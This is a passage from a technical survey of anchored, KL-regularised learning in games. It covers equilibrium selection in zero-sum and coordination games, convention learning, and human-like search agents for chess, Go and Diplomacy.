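| Pennies with a duplicated action: chance of the first copy | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.504 |
| Skewed game with one safe action: chance of the first action | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.275 | 0.332 |
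| Skewed game with two free probabilities: chance of the first action | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.246 | 0.332 |
| Kuhn poker: chance of bluffing | 0.201 | 0.180 | 0.068 | 0.203 |

In the first two games, uniform play is already an equilibrium, so R-NaD and CFR+ started at the maximum-entropy equilibrium. The skewed games are a better test, and only R-NaD reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium in them. Fictitious play came close to it in Kuhn poker but in none of the other games. Leal treats this as an unexplained anomaly.

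Leal also compared R-NaD with CFR+ on the 180 random matrix games mentioned earlier, each with a mixed 2×2 core and one to three safe actions. Both methods converged in 162 of them. R-NaD reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium in all 162, with a largest error of 0.0006, while CFR+ ended at a lower-entropy equilibrium in 94%. These games all have a fully mixed equilibrium, so the argument above predicts R-NaD's result. The CFR+ result is more informative because no theory predicted which equilibrium it would reach.

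More computation does not bring the result closer to maximum entropy. In the skewed game with one safe action, raising the number of iterations from 2,000 to 200,000 moved CFR+ further away, from 0.272 to 0.283, even though its exploitability fell. The rule of ignoring negative regrets is not the cause, although it is a common explanation. When Leal replaced that rule in plain CFR with an exponential one, the result rose from 0.293 to 0.334.

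Under the exponential rule, circling causes the drift. When player 2 strays from equilibrium by a small amount e, the first risky action earns 4e more than the safe one and the second earns 2e less. Starting from uniform play, the payoffs can therefore only move the policy along a curve on which the first risky action's probability times the square of the second's equals the cube of the safe action's. On that curve, the safe action is most likely at the equilibrium, where its probability is 0.346. A learner that circles plays the safe action less often at every other point on its loop, so its average policy also plays it less often. R-NaD stops circling and settles at the equilibrium. CFR and CFR+ use a different formula, but they may drift away from the safe action in a similar way.

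### Kuhn poker and other sequential games

R-NaD missed the maximum-entropy equilibrium only in Kuhn poker, the one sequential game in these studies. It bluffed with probability 0.180 instead of 0.201, but the policy it reached was still an exact equilibrium and had 99.7% of the maximum entropy.

*The Curvature Shadow* (Leal, 2026) examined this gap by varying the pull strength, λ. Lowering λ from 0.80 to 0.18 raised the bluffing probability from 0.179 to 0.189, which nearly halved the gap. At λ = 0.10, play began to circle. The gap also closely matched √(2δ/κ), where δ is the missing entropy and κ is the curvature of the entropy at its peak, and Leal concluded that the gap is a removable artefact. The match does not support that conclusion, because any point near a smooth peak satisfies the formula, whether or not learning would eventually reach the peak. The shrinking of the gap as the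 pull weakened does support it.

Leal suspects that the gap arises because play reaches some decisions more often than others. The left-or-right game suggests another possible cause. Player 2's equilibrium policy in Kuhn poker never folds a King or calls with a Jack, so the game has no fully mixed equilibrium. While player 2 still makes those mistakes, some of player 1's equilibrium policies earn more than others. Both explanations fit a gap that shrinks as λ shrinks, and no experiment has distinguished between them.

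"Closest" is also harder to define in a sequential game. The proof for fixed anchors still holds if the penalty compares whole plans of play, because each player's penalty then depends only on its own policy. However, most programs penalise individual decisions. In Kuhn poker, the equilibrium closest to uniform play has a bluffing probability of 0.201 if all decisions are weighted equally, but 0.216 if they are weighted by how often play reaches them. The observed values are all below 0.19 and do not show which of these two equilibria the agents approach.

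Leal conjectures that the closest-equilibrium rule for moving anchors holds in all two-player zero-sum games. The left-or-right game is a counterexample to the exact rule at a fixed λ. A version in which λ also tends to zero remains plausible but unproven for sequential games with per-decision penalties. Results with anchors other than uniform play give further reason for caution. When Leal biased R-NaD's first anchor in Kuhn poker towards or away from betting, the final bluffing probability ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. It moved in the predicted direction for moderate biases, but at extreme biases it fell while the predicted probability kept rising.

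### Choosing an equilibrium on purpose

If the anchor selects the equilibrium, a designer can choose an equilibrium by setting the anchor. In the later study on steering, Leal set the anchor to a chosen equilibrium and trained with λ = 0.5 in five of the six games, with nine targets per game and 20 runs per target. The final policy missed the target by an average of 0.002 when the anchor stayed fixed and 0.007 when it started at the target and then followed the learner. With the moving anchor, the median exploitability was 0.00005.

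An anchor that is already an equilibrium is also the equilibrium of the regularised game, so success with fixed anchors mainly confirms that the program works. The results with moving anchors also show that the choice of equilibrium persists when the anchor is reset often. In Kuhn poker, with the anchor reset every 10 updates, a target of 0.30 gave 0.318 and a target of 0.03 gave 0.069. Small neural networks followed the anchor about as well as a table of probabilities did.

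In the earlier control experiment, policies ended at the anchor's bluffing probability. Those that started at 0.05 with an anchor at 0.30 ended at 0.300, and those that started at 0.30 with an anchor at 0.05 ended at 0.050. With λ = 0.5 and η = 1, less than 2% of the starting policy's weight remains after ten updates of magnetic mirror descent. Without an anchor, the starting point can decide the outcome. Anagnostides and Penna prove that, in games where players choose arbitrary numbers instead of probabilities, optimistic gradient learning converges to the equilibrium nearest its starting point.

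Anchors outside the equilibrium set are a harder test of the closest-equilibrium rule. Leal mixed equilibrium policies with uniform play in 75 combinations, kept each mixture fixed as the anchor, and compared the outcome with the predicted closest equilibrium. The regression line had a slope of 0.969, where 1 would be perfect, and the average error was 0.012. Part of this error comes from the measurement, because a policy outside the equilibrium set has no exact position along it. Measuring each policy by its nearest equilibrium reduced the average error to 0.004.

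These policies were still exploitable. In Kuhn poker, weakening the pull of one such anchor from λ = 2 to 0.35 lowered the bluffing probability from 0.311 to 0.162, close to the predicted 0.152, but exploitability only fell from 0.25 to 0.085, which is still more than the 1/18 of a chip that player 1 loses per hand in equilibrium. At λ = 0.25, learning became unstable. A designer who wants a particular equilibrium should therefore compute it first and use it as the initial anchor. The outcome is harder to predict when the initial anchor expresses a vaguer preference. A moving anchor that began with a general tilt towards the safe action ended at 0.115, where the rule predicted 0.029.

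Steering also failed near the edge of the equilibrium set in the skewed game. With a moving anchor, learning ended at 0.186 for a target of 0.32 and at 0.196 for a target of 0.28, and both results were equilibria. The game with two free probabilities had the same problem. The median error over 21 targets was 0.0005, but the average error for the six targets nearest the edge was 0.139. A likely cause is that Leal's program approximates each update, using four gradient steps in these games, whereas exact updates would leave an equilibrium anchor where it is.

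The original step size was too large for some games to converge. The error was less visible in matching pennies with a safe action, where learning reached policies with an exploitability of about 0.0007, but their probability of playing the safe action varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.10. One run in an earlier version of the study had landed near the maximum-entropy equilibrium by luck. Cutting the step size to a quarter removed the variation. Low exploitability therefore does not show that the anchor selected the equilibrium, and an experimenter needs several runs or a known answer to check this.

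### What the choice changes

Every equilibrium policy guarantees the value of the game, so the choice of equilibrium does not affect the result against a best-responding opponent. In Leal's Kuhn poker runs, player 1's worst-case result was about −1/18 for all nine targets, and the nine results differed by at most 0.00014.

The choice of equilibrium matters against opponents who make mistakes, and which one is better depends on the mistake. If player 2 folds a King to a bet with probability f, player 1 profits only when bluffing, and gains bf/2 chips per hand. If player 2 instead bets with a Queen after a check with probability g, player 1 profits only after checking with a King, and gains (1 − 3b)g/6. When player 2 makes the mistake 10% of the time, the policy with b = 1/3 gains 0.017 chips per hand from the folded Kings and nothing from the bets with a Queen, while the policy with b = 0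 does the reverse. Player 2 loses no chips on average by folding a Queen too often against any of these policies, because calling and folding with it have the same expected value.

Leal tested the Kuhn poker policies from R-NaD and CFR+ against 25 opponents who folded or called too often. R-NaD's policy did at least as well as CFR+'s against every opponent, and its largest advantage was 0.018 chips per hand. This is probably because it bluffs more, rather than because it has higher entropy. The steering study found that the payoff against an opponent who folds too often rises steadily with the bluffing probability, even beyond the maximum-entropy point. In the two skewed matrix games, CFR+'s policy did better against 17 of the 25 opponents, and the differences were below 0.01.

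Game theorists have other tie-breaking rules that target mistakes directly. A Nash equilibrium can include bad play at decisions that equilibrium play never reaches. In an extensive-form perfect equilibrium, players allow for a tiny probability that anyone will "tremble" and pick any action, which gives them a reason to play well everywhere. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) found that computing equilibria with such trembles produced much stronger play at rarely reached decisions, without slowing convergence overall. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) argues that the standard refinements of Nash equilibrium have limitations in sequential games with hidden information, and proposes an alternative.

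Some methods combine trembles with regularisation. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) follows the equilibria of a series of games that include both, and *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) adjusts the size of the trembles during training.

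## Can an anchor lead players to a better equilibrium?

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, but when players' interests partly agree, one equilibrium can be better for everyone. The standard example is the stag hunt, where two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Each gets 4 if both hunt stag, a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who chooses hare always gets 3. The game has three equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 0.75, which leaves the other indifferent between the two choices. Each player's expected payoff is 4 in the first equilibrium and 3 in the other two.

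The regularised equilibrium may also no longer be unique if the pull towards the anchor is too weak to overcome the way the players' incentives interact. These incentives cancel out in zero-sum games, but in the stag hunt they reinforce each other, because the more one player hunts stag, the more the other gains from doing so.

### What learning still guarantees

A learning method has no regret if, in the long run, the player does at least as well on average as any single fixed policy would have done. If all players learn this way, the distribution of their joint play over time approaches a **coarse correlated equilibrium**. This is a probability distribution over joint outcomes in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed policy while the others played as before. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices can be correlated.

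In a two-player zero-sum game this is enough, because each player's average policy is then an equilibrium policy. In the stag hunt it guarantees little. Suppose both players hunt stag in 45% of rounds and both hunt hare in 25%. In the remaining 30%, one hunts stag while the other hunts hare, and each player is equally often the one hunting stag. Each player's average payoff is 3. Always hunting hare would also give 3, and always hunting stag would give 2.4, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium even though the players often fail to coordinate.

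Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, prove that learners with a pull towards uniform play have bounded regret in every game, if the entropy bonus counts as part of the payoff. Their average play therefore approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the regularised game. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in general, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of other problems that have no known efficient method. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, give every player its own anchor and propose two algorithms. One finds a regularised Nash equilibrium but assumes that a solver for such equilibria is already available. The other, a form of mirror descent, runs efficiently but reaches only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

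Potential games are easier because a single function tracks how much any player gains by changing its own policy. Any policies that maximise this function are an equilibrium, so the search for one becomes ordinary optimisation. Chen and Zhang (2026) use this fact in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*. Leonardos and Piliouras show that their learners always increase the potential plus λ times each player's entropy, and so converge to quantal response equilibria.

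The stag hunt is a potential game. If p and q are the players' probabilities of hunting stag, its potential is 4pq − 3p − 3q + 3. This equals 1 at all-stag and 3 at all-hare, so a method that maximises the potential selects the equilibrium with the lower payoff for both players. This happens because the potential changes by the amount a player gains or loses by deviating alone, and a lone deviator loses 3 from all-hare but only 1 from all-stag.

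### An anchor in the stag hunt

Let both players have an anchor that hunts stag with probability t, and let p be the probability at the regularised equilibrium. Stag is worth 4p and hare 3, so the anchored formula gives

logit p = (4p − 3)/λ + logit t,

where logit p is log( p/(1 − p) ). Players with the same anchor and λ always end up with the same p, because each player's response rises with the other's p.

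The left side of the equation has slope 1/(p(1 − p)), which is at least 4, and the right side has slope 4/λ. The equation therefore has only one solution when λ is at least 1. The table shows how this solution changes as λ falls.

| λ | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 | t = 0.8 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
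| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

As λ falls further, the first two columns tend to all-hare and the last two to all-stag. The mixed equilibrium, t = 0.75, separates the two outcomes. If t is below 0.75, no solution can lie between t and 0.75, because both the payoffs and the anchor would push p down there. The path starts at t when λ is very large, so it cannot cross into the region that leads to stag. When t is above 0.75, the same argument applies with the directions reversed.

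The closest-equilibrium rule from zero-sum games fails here. At t = 0.7, the mixed equilibrium is closest to the anchor, followed by all-stag and then all-hare, yet lowering λ leads to all-hare.

The result also depends on starting with a strong pull. With t = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the equation has three solutions, at about 0.03, 0.45 and 0.98. Players who start below 0.45 drift to 0.03, even though their anchor strongly favours stag. The anchor still helps, since without it they would have to start above 0.75 to reach all-stag. When λ exceeds about 0.61, the two lower solutions disappear, and players reach the stag equilibrium from any starting point. A designer who wants the anchor to determine the equilibrium should therefore begin with a pull strong enough to leave only one solution, then weaken it slowly.

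A unique equilibrium is not necessarily a good one. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) studies learners in large coordination games with random payoffs and finds a critical exploration rate above which every starting point leads to the same equilibrium. It suggests using this rate to avoid the worst equilibria. In the stag hunt with a uniform anchor, the corresponding λ is about 0.28, and just above it, players almost always choose hare in the only equilibrium.

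### Older theories of equilibrium selection

Economists studied this kind of path long before agents were trained with anchors. McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibria form a curve as the noise in players' choices shrinks. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) describes a unique branch of this curve that starts at uniform play and ends at a single Nash equilibrium, so the branch can be used to select an equilibrium. Weakening a uniform anchor follows the same branch. In the stag hunt, it leads to all-hare.

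One practical difference is that the branch can double back, and following it exactly would then require raising λ for a while. Learners whose λ only falls have to jump instead. In the stag hunt with t = 0.74, their probability of hunting stag drops abruptly from about 0.63 to 0.25 near λ = 0.93. This jump lands further along the same branch, but in other games it might not.

The other difference is that a designer decides what counts as uniform by choosing how to list the actions. If the game lists four identical ways of hunting stag and one of hunting hare, a uniform anchor puts a total probability of 0.8 on hunting stag, and lowering λ then leads every player to hunt stag.

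Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure starts from a prior, a shared guess about how each player will play. In its linear version, each player responds to a mixture of the prior and the other player's actual policy, and the procedure follows the equilibria as the weight on the actual policy rises from 0 to 1. In the stag hunt with a common prior t, the procedure has the same threshold as the anchor, t = 0.75. Below that threshold, hare is the best response to the prior, and it becomes more attractive as the weight shifts to a partner who also hunts hare.

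The two methods can lead to different equilibria when the players differ. Suppose the prior probability of hunting stag is 0.9 for player 1 and 0.6 for player 2. In the tracing procedure, player 1 starts with hare because it thinks player 2 is too unlikely to hunt stag. Player 2 starts with stag but switches to hare when the weight on actual play reaches one sixth, so the procedure ends at all-hare. If 0.9 and 0.6 are anchors instead, lowering λ leads to all-stag. A prior affects only what the other player expects, but an anchor changes how its owner plays. Player 1 therefore hunts stag most of the time while the pull is strong, which raises player 2's probability of hunting stag to 0.72 by λ = 1.

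Leonardos and Piliouras found that strengthening and then removing the pull towards a uniform anchor takes stag hunters to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the equilibrium whose action does better on average against a partner who chooses by tossing a fair coin. They also proved that the resulting gain or loss in payoffs can be arbitrarily large. Suppose joint stag hunting gives each player 1,000 and hunting hare gives 1. If a lone stag hunter gets 0, a temporary strong pull can raise players' payoffs from 1 to 1,000. If a lone stag hunter loses 2,000, it can lower the payoffs of players who were hunting stag from 1,000 to 1.

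The rule is more complicated when players rank the equilibria differently. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (Dong and Zhang, 2026) studies games in which players earn something only if they all choose the same action, but may value each action differently. Its penalty is the sum of the logarithms of a player's probabilities, which amounts to the reversed divergence KL(τ, π) with a uniform anchor. With two players, the path from uniform play leads to the action for which the square roots of the two players' payoffs have the largest sum.

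For example, suppose action A gives the players payoffs of 16 and 1, and action B gives them 5 each. The square roots sum to 5 for A and about 4.5 for B, so the path leads to A. In this kind of game, the risk-dominant action is the one with the larger product of payoffs, which is B (25 against 16). The path can also lead to the action with the smaller total payoff. If A gives 9 and 1 and B gives 4.5 each, the path leads to B, although A has the larger total.

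An action that is better than all the others for every player is always selected under Dong and Zhang's criterion, so in these games even a uniform anchor leads to the outcome everyone prefers. The stag hunt differs because hunting hare gives a payoff even without coordination. The square-root rule fails with as few as three players. If A gives them payoffs of 16, 1 and 1 and B gives them 4.41 each, the rule selects B but the path leads to A. The proof also doesn't carry over to the ordinary KL(π, τ) penalty, for which no comparable rule is known in games with many actions.

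### Learning a group's convention from a few observations

An agent that joins an existing group needs to play the group's equilibrium, even if a better one exists. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, give the agent a simulator of the game and a few recorded situations, each with the action that a group member took. The agent trains copies of all the players by self-play and adds the log-likelihood of the recorded actions to the objective, which rewards agreement with the records. This term equals −KL(τ, π) plus a constant, averaged over the recorded situations, so the method anchors play to a policy that the designer knows only from samples.

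The method assumes that the group already plays some equilibrium. Games have far fewer equilibria than policies, so a few observations may be enough to identify the one the group plays, even when they are far too few to copy the group's behaviour.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a version of this for a simpler learning rule, in which two players take turns switching to a best response. The observations change only the starting policy, setting its action in each recorded situation to the group's. The proof covers games with strategic complements, where moving one player closer to a convention never moves the other player's best response away from it. Adding observations then never removes a starting point from the convention's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to the convention, and there is always at least one observation that enlarges the basin.

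The theorem covers only starting points, because a lasting pull can create new equilibria. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent who makes the same choice. Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, as is everyone choosing B. If one agent is forced to choose A, there is a new equilibrium in which the other four choose B. Weakening the pull to zero would remove this risk. The experiments kept the pull fixed at λ = 1, but the resulting policies still appeared to fit the group's equilibrium.

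The first experiment was a traffic game with ten agents on a grid. Each agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, self-play produced two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Agents that had learned one convention did badly among agents that had learned the other. Twenty observations of one convention, two for each agent, were enough to guide training to that convention. Behavioural cloning on the same data did not produce a competent driver.

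In the second experiment, a speaker saw which of three landmarks was the goal and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to go there. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign different symbols to the landmarks, so separately trained pairs could not understand each other. Cloning was enough for the speaker, which only had to map three goals to three symbols, but it failed badly for the listener, which also had to move. Adding observations to self-play gave high payoffs in both roles.

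The third experiment, a stag hunt on an 8 × 8 grid, bears most directly on finding a better equilibrium. Stepping on a plant gave a reward of 1, and stepping on the stag together gave each player 5. Ordinary self-play did not find joint hunting in any run, because hunting gives no reward unless the partner also hunts. To produce partners that hunted, the researchers had to change the rewards during training, giving none for plants and a small one for hunting alone. Self-play in the original game often reached joint hunting when it was given a moderate number of observations of these partners. The agent then received more reward with its partner than two agents trained together by ordinary self-play did with each other.

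These experiments used only groups of trained agents, so the results do not show how well the method works when people follow a convention loosely. The method also needs each action paired with the situation in which it occurred, as *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) notes.

### Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so all-defect is the only equilibrium and an anchor has no other equilibrium to select. Repeating the game creates more equilibria, because players can reward cooperation in later rounds.

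Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Markov Games*, looked for equilibria in which each player's action depends on what both did in the previous round. They penalised departures from an anchor taken from an earlier experiment with human players. The penalty was a KL divergence between occupancy measures, which record how often each combination of situation and action occurs over the long run. They reduced the penalty towards zero during the computation. The table gives the probability of cooperating after each outcome.

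| Previous round | Human players | After weakening the pull |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Only the other defected | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Only the player defected | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Both defected | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The new policy earned 0.48 per player, compared with 0.46 for the human one. Exploitability, measured here as the most that one player could gain by deviating from any starting situation, changed more, falling from 0.47 to 0.00014. Small changes to human play were therefore enough to bring it very close to an equilibrium.

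The human data contributed little to the payoff. When Gemp and colleagues replaced the human anchor with an entropy bonus on the occupancy measure and weakened that instead, they found another near-equilibrium worth 0.47. Two other methods, alternating gradient descent and a program that follows quantal response paths, both ended at mutual defection, which is worth 0.33. The occupancy bonus probably helped because it makes players visit every situation, including mutual cooperation. An ordinary entropy bonus randomises actions within each situation but does not favour situations that players rarely reach.

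Neither anchor led to the best outcome. The well-known strategy of repeating a successful action and changing an unsuccessful one scores 0.67 when both players use it, so the human anchor produced less than half of the possible gain over mutual defection. The algorithm also adjusts both players centrally with full knowledge of the game and has no convergence guarantee, so its success does not show that separate learners with human anchors would end up cooperating.

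### How an anchor can lock in a bad convention

An anchor copied from a group that hunts hare leads back to hare. Weakening the pull leads to all-stag only if t, the anchor's probability of stag, exceeds the payoff of hare divided by the payoff of joint stag hunting. If 5% of the group's recorded choices are stag, joint hunting would have to pay more than 60, which is 20 times the payoff of hare. A designer who trains on old records may therefore preserve a convention long after a much better one has become available.

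*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives an example in which changing the pull lets players escape a convention. Two players earn 10 and 2 if both choose their first action, 5 and 4 if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. Both have uniform anchors, with λ = 1 for player 1 and λ = 2 for player 2. They start near the second action, choosing the first with probabilities 0.05 and 0.14. Player 1's λ then rises until only one equilibrium remains, and returns to 1. The players end up choosing the first action with probabilities of about 0.997 and 0.73. They stay there even though every setting is back at its original value, an effect economists and physicists call hysteresis.

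The paper describes the original equilibrium as inefficient, but only player 1 gains from the change. Player 1's average winnings rise from about 4.2 to 7.3, while player 2's fall from 3.3 to 1.5. The total is higher, but whether the new convention is better depends on whose payoff counts.

A shared bias can also determine which convention a group of language models adopts. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) had agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same name from a list of ten. In five models with complete records, the agents matched on the first name in the list in each of the first 20 interactions. When each agent saw the list in its own random order, these models needed 75 to 129 interactions to reach a convention. The shared order acted as an anchor, although the agents' objective had no added penalty.

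The researchers then introduced agents committed to a different name. Among people, a committed minority of about 25% can overturn this kind of convention. Two models switched at 20%, five needed 30% or more, and two never switched at any fraction tested. Two others formed no convention. The agents had no payoff reason to prefer one name to another, so this measures how firmly they held to a convention, not whether they would give up a bad one for a good one. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that social norms about relying on AI can similarly become self-reinforcing, even when everyone would be better off with different ones.

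### Players who choose their own anchors

Players may have different anchors, and the result then depends on both. In the stag hunt, a player with a high anchor can bring a partner with a lower one to play stag, but only if the partner's anchor is not too low. When one player's anchor is 0.9, weakening both pulls leads to all-stag if the other's anchor is 0.6, but to all-hare if it is 0.5.

This gives players a reason to choose their anchors strategically. Two players with anchors of 0.6 end up at all-hare and earn 3 each. If one of them switches to 0.9, both end up at all-stag and earn 4 each. The incentive is weaker if the pull stays strong. At λ = 1, the switch raises that player's average payoff from 2.74 to 2.91 and its partner's from 2.74 to 3.41. The player who takes the risk of switching gains less than its partner, so each might prefer to let the other switch.

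When players disagree about the best equilibrium, each has an incentive to lean its anchor towards its own favourite. Suppose two friends earn nothing unless they attend the same concert. One gets 3 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky, and the other the reverse. If the Bach lover's anchor leans slightly towards Bach and the other's is uniform, weakening the pull leads both to Bach. The Stravinsky lover can reverse this with a stronger lean towards Stravinsky. If both lean equally towards their favourites, the exact path leads to a mixed equilibrium in which each goes to its own favourite 60% of the time. They then often miss each other and average only 1.2, less than the 2 either would get by giving way. That equilibrium is unstable when the pull is weak, so in practice some small accident of training would probably decide which concert they both attend.

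Choosing an anchor is equivalent to misreporting payoffs to one's own agent. By the anchored formula, replacing τ with τ′ has the same effect as adding λ · log( τ′(a)/τ(a) ) to the value of each action a. For example, raising the stag hunter's anchor probability of stag from 0.6 to 0.9 at λ = 1 is like overstating the value of stag relative to hare by 1.79.

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies this kind of manipulation for agents that minimise regret on behalf of human users, for example in online auctions. It treats the users' choice of what to tell their agents as a game, called a meta-game. In the three classes of games analysed, users generally had an incentive to misreport their parameters, and the results could differ greatly from what standard analysis would predict. The agents had no anchors, so how far the finding applies to anchored learners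 is untested.

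## Do anchors learned from human games make agents both strong and human-like?

Behavioural cloning produces an anchor that already follows human conventions, but the clone is usually weaker than the people it copies. Jacob and colleagues describe this pattern in the Maia chess models. The weakest models can beat the players they imitate, because individual players' odd mistakes average out. But the models' strength rises much more slowly than that of the players they are trained on, and the model of players rated 1900 to 1999 plays clearly below that level in all but the fastest games. In Go, clones trained on master games have stalled at mid-expert level. A likely reason is that strong players find many moves by calculating ahead, while a clone has to predict those moves without doing the calculation.

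Self-play from scratch has the opposite weakness, which is clear in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Every turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's move, and winning is almost impossible without such help. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they signal through their orders. A player wins by holding 18 centres. If nobody does, each player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The average score is therefore 1/7, or 14.3%.

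*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy by self-play without human data. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of the game, but in the full game it did well only among copies of itself. When Jacob and colleagues tested it on human games, its most probable order matched the human player's only 29.1% of the time.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program of 2019, had already combined human data with self-play. It started from cloned policies and kept a KL penalty towards them during training to "aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity". Jacob and colleagues instead wanted the penalty to keep play human-like for its own sake.

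### Tree search around a human clone

Anchoring an agent to human play in chess and Go takes no new algorithm, because the standard tree search already approximates an anchored solution. The anchor is the network's initial policy, and the strength of the pull is about C/√N after N simulations, where C is a constant. AlphaZero learns its initial policy from self-play. Jacob and colleagues instead used a policy trained to imitate human players, with a value estimate also learned from human games.

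The Maia team had earlier found that search made their models much worse at predicting human moves, but they had used a standard engine's settings. Jacob and colleagues tried a range of values for C, with 50 simulations per move. The table gives the percentage of human moves that matched the program's first choice, with a standard error of about 0.1. The λ in each heading is C/√50.

| Players predicted | Clone alone | C = 10 (λ ≈ 1.4) | C = 5 (0.7) | C = 2 (0.28) | C = 1 (0.14) | C = 0.5 (0.07) |
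|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

An agent predicts human play better than the clone does if its pull towards the clone is moderate, but worse if the pull is weak. In chess, the largest gain over the clone rises from 0.2 points for the weakest group of players to 1.1 for the strongest, and the pull that gives the best predictions is weaker for the strongest group. Both trends fit the idea that stronger players calculate more and respond to smaller differences in value. The gain was even larger when a model predicted players rated above those it had learned from.

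Search also made the programs much stronger. In 1,000 games per setting, programs with some settings beat the clone more than 90% of the time while also predicting people's moves better than it did. Both sides sampled moves from their policies, so the clone sometimes played low-probability blunders, which made it easier to beat. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people, so the results do not show that search brings the 1900 model up to the level of 1900-rated players.

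With only 50 simulations, the visit shares only roughly approximate the anchored policy. For a position with 30 legal moves, the error bound given earlier allows a share to be off by up to 0.36. Moves the search never visits get a share of zero, although people sometimes play them. When Jacob and colleagues corrected the shares using the theory of Grill and colleagues, search improved the whole predicted distribution of moves as well as the first choice.

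### piKL-Hedge step by step

This kind of tree search requires players to move in turn with full information. Diplomacy players move simultaneously, and they may need to randomise so that others cannot predict them. For such games Jacob and colleagues designed piKL-Hedge, which each player runs as follows:

1. Set a running total S(a) to zero for every action a under consideration.
2. After t completed rounds, make the next policy proportional to exp( [ηS(a) + tλη · log τ(a)] / (1 + tλη) ).
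3. Draw an action from this policy, and observe the actions that the other players drew from theirs.
4. For every action a, played or not, add to S(a) the payoff it would have earned against those opponents.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then return the average of all the policies.

The first policy is uniform because t and all the totals are zero. As t grows, the 1 in the denominator becomes negligible and the exponent approaches log τ(a) + S(a)/(tλ). Since S(a)/t is the action's average payoff so far, the policy approaches the usual anchored solution, with the opponents' past actions used in place of their current policies. When λ = 0, the rule reduces to exp(ηS(a)), the exponential rule that circles in matching pennies. The two bounds for fixed anchors apply to the average that step 5 returns.

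In Diplomacy, a unit has about 26 valid orders on average, so a player with many units has far too many combinations of orders to examine. The program treats each turn as a separate game. A cloned network supplies up to 30 likely combinations per player, and a value network trained on human games estimates the score each joint choice would lead to. The program then runs piKL-Hedge with the clone as every player's anchor.

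Because scores lie between 0 and 1, even a small λ pulls play noticeably towards the clone. Suppose the clone gives one set of orders a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the second would raise the expected score by 0.05. The anchored solution plays the second set 15% of the time at λ = 0.1, 94% at λ = 0.01 and almost always at λ = 0.001.

Jacob and colleagues measured how accurately the programs predicted orders in 226 human games, and tested their strength in 700-game matches, with one program playing six copies of the clone in each game. At λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, its score was about 5% higher than that of unanchored search, and its accuracy about 6% higher. The unanchored programs also chose from the clone's 30 suggestions, so limiting the options to human-like ones was not enough to keep play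 human-like.

Anchored search may have scored higher because unanchored search is computed for an equilibrium that these opponents don't play. The advantage may be small against a more varied field. In a pool of eight programs, piKL-Hedge scored 32.9% and its unanchored counterpart 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The clone scored 7.9%. Unlike in chess and Go, anchored search did not clearly predict people better than the clone did at any setting.

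### Pull strengths as types of player

A single λ implies that people become exponentially less likely to choose an action as its expected value falls. But players vary in skill, and the same player may calculate carefully on one turn and rely on habit on the next. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore replaced the single λ with a probability distribution over several values in DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). In each round of the calculation, every player draws a λ and uses the policy for that value. Each λ represents a type of player, and types with a larger λ stay closer to human habit.

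A mixture of types predicts serious mistakes much more often than a single λ that predicts small mistakes at the same rate. Suppose two actions are equally likely under the anchor, but one is worth 0.05 less. If λ is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, players choose the worse action 9.6% of the time on average, the same as with a single λ of about 0.022. If the difference in value is 0.2, the mixture predicts the worse action 3% of the time, and the single λ about once in 8,000 turns.

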